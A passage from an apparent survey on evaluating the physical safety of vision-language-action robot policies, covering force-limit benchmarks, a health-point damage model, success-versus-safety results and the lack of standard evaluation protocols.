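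The organisers later ran the top three entries on real robots. They had to add another safety layer, partly because delays of about 40 milliseconds could make movements that were reasonable in simulation unsafe. Liu and colleagues conclude that policies trained with penalties can keep to the limits in familiar situations but may fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones.

### Benchmarks that record force or damage for VLAs

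Several benchmarks from 2026 measure what VLAs do to their surroundings. Fan and colleagues added safety checks to two existing collections of simulated tasks without changing the tasks. The checks cover contact force, joint torque, self-collision, slipping or tilted objects, and nearby objects the robot displaces. The force limit is 200 N, a stand-in based on the ISO limits for contact with people.

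Of the 18 policies tested on tabletop tasks, 15 succeeded more than 90% of the time, but each of those 15 broke a safety limit in 18% to 28% of attempts. In kitchen tasks, policies broke a limit in 38% to 56% of their successful attempts. The policy with the highest kitchen success rate, 81.9%, stayed within all limits in only 50.1% of attempts and ranked sixth of nine on safety.

These percentages depend on the limits. Rah and Oh's simulated gears, which broke at about 38 N, could all break under forces within a 200 N limit. Halving the force limit also changed the safety rankings considerably. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every policy violated a limit, so the cause may be the task or the limit rather than the policies. The simulator smooths out brief impacts, so its peak forces are only approximate. A small test on a real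 arm checked for only two kinds of violation but still found that 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe.

*OopsieVerse* estimates damage instead of applying one force limit to everything. Each object starts with 100 health points. At every simulation step, the software separates the contact force into a part that acts along the object's acceleration, as in an impact, and a remainder that mostly squeezes it. A weighted sum of the two gives the load, and

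lost health = Λ · max(0, load − threshold)

where Λ sets how quickly that object takes damage. With a threshold of 38 N and Λ = 0.5, a load of 58 N for one step removes 10 points. A load of 37 N removes nothing, however often the robot repeats it, so the model misses slow wear. Users also have to set the parameters for each object by hand.

Most of the 32 tasks offer an easy shortcut that risks damage, so the large gap for the microwave door doesn't predict how often GR00T would cause damage in ordinary use. The percentages in that test fit 25 attempts per task, not the 30 that Balaji and colleagues report. Their test on a real arm is more direct. They trained one policy on demonstrations collected without damage feedback and another after removing every demonstration that caused noticeable damage. The first policy completed 70% of 20 trials and the second completed 75%. Unsafe behaviour,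 such as spilling water on a laptop or toppling something fragile, fell from 75% to 15%.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides attempts into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. It also adds up a penalty while the robot is close to a limit and counts the steps the robot spends there. In one attempt to lift a pot, the robot succeeded but spent 62% of the time too close to at least one hazard.

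Their most capable model with complete results was also the safest. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 48% of attempts, and an eighth of those successes were unsafe. ACT succeeded in 32%, and three-eighths of its successes were unsafe. This is evidence against a simple trade-off between ability and safety, although Fan and colleagues found only a weak link between success and safety among policies tested on the same group of tasks. Comparing different models doesn't show what happens when an engineer makes the same model move faster. None of these three benchmarks includes task time among its main measures.

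### Missing standards

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues found no standard protocol for evaluating contact-force safety. Public datasets rarely contain detailed force recordings matched to failures, or the near misses from which a robot could learn to recover. Existing benchmarks have few tasks that involve soft objects, tools or several stages.

Until a standard exists, they recommend that every study report at least task success, the number and severity of violations, efficiency, and the variation between training runs. Where possible, a study should also measure physical quantities such as maximum force, and repeat the tests with different friction, stiffness or positions. It should state how much tuning each method received, since a carefully tuned method can beat a better one that nobody tuned.

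Zhang and colleagues know of no published study showing that giving a VLA a written force limit is enough alone to reduce the forces measured on a real robot. Testing this would require running the same robot with and without the instruction while keeping the low-level controller unchanged.
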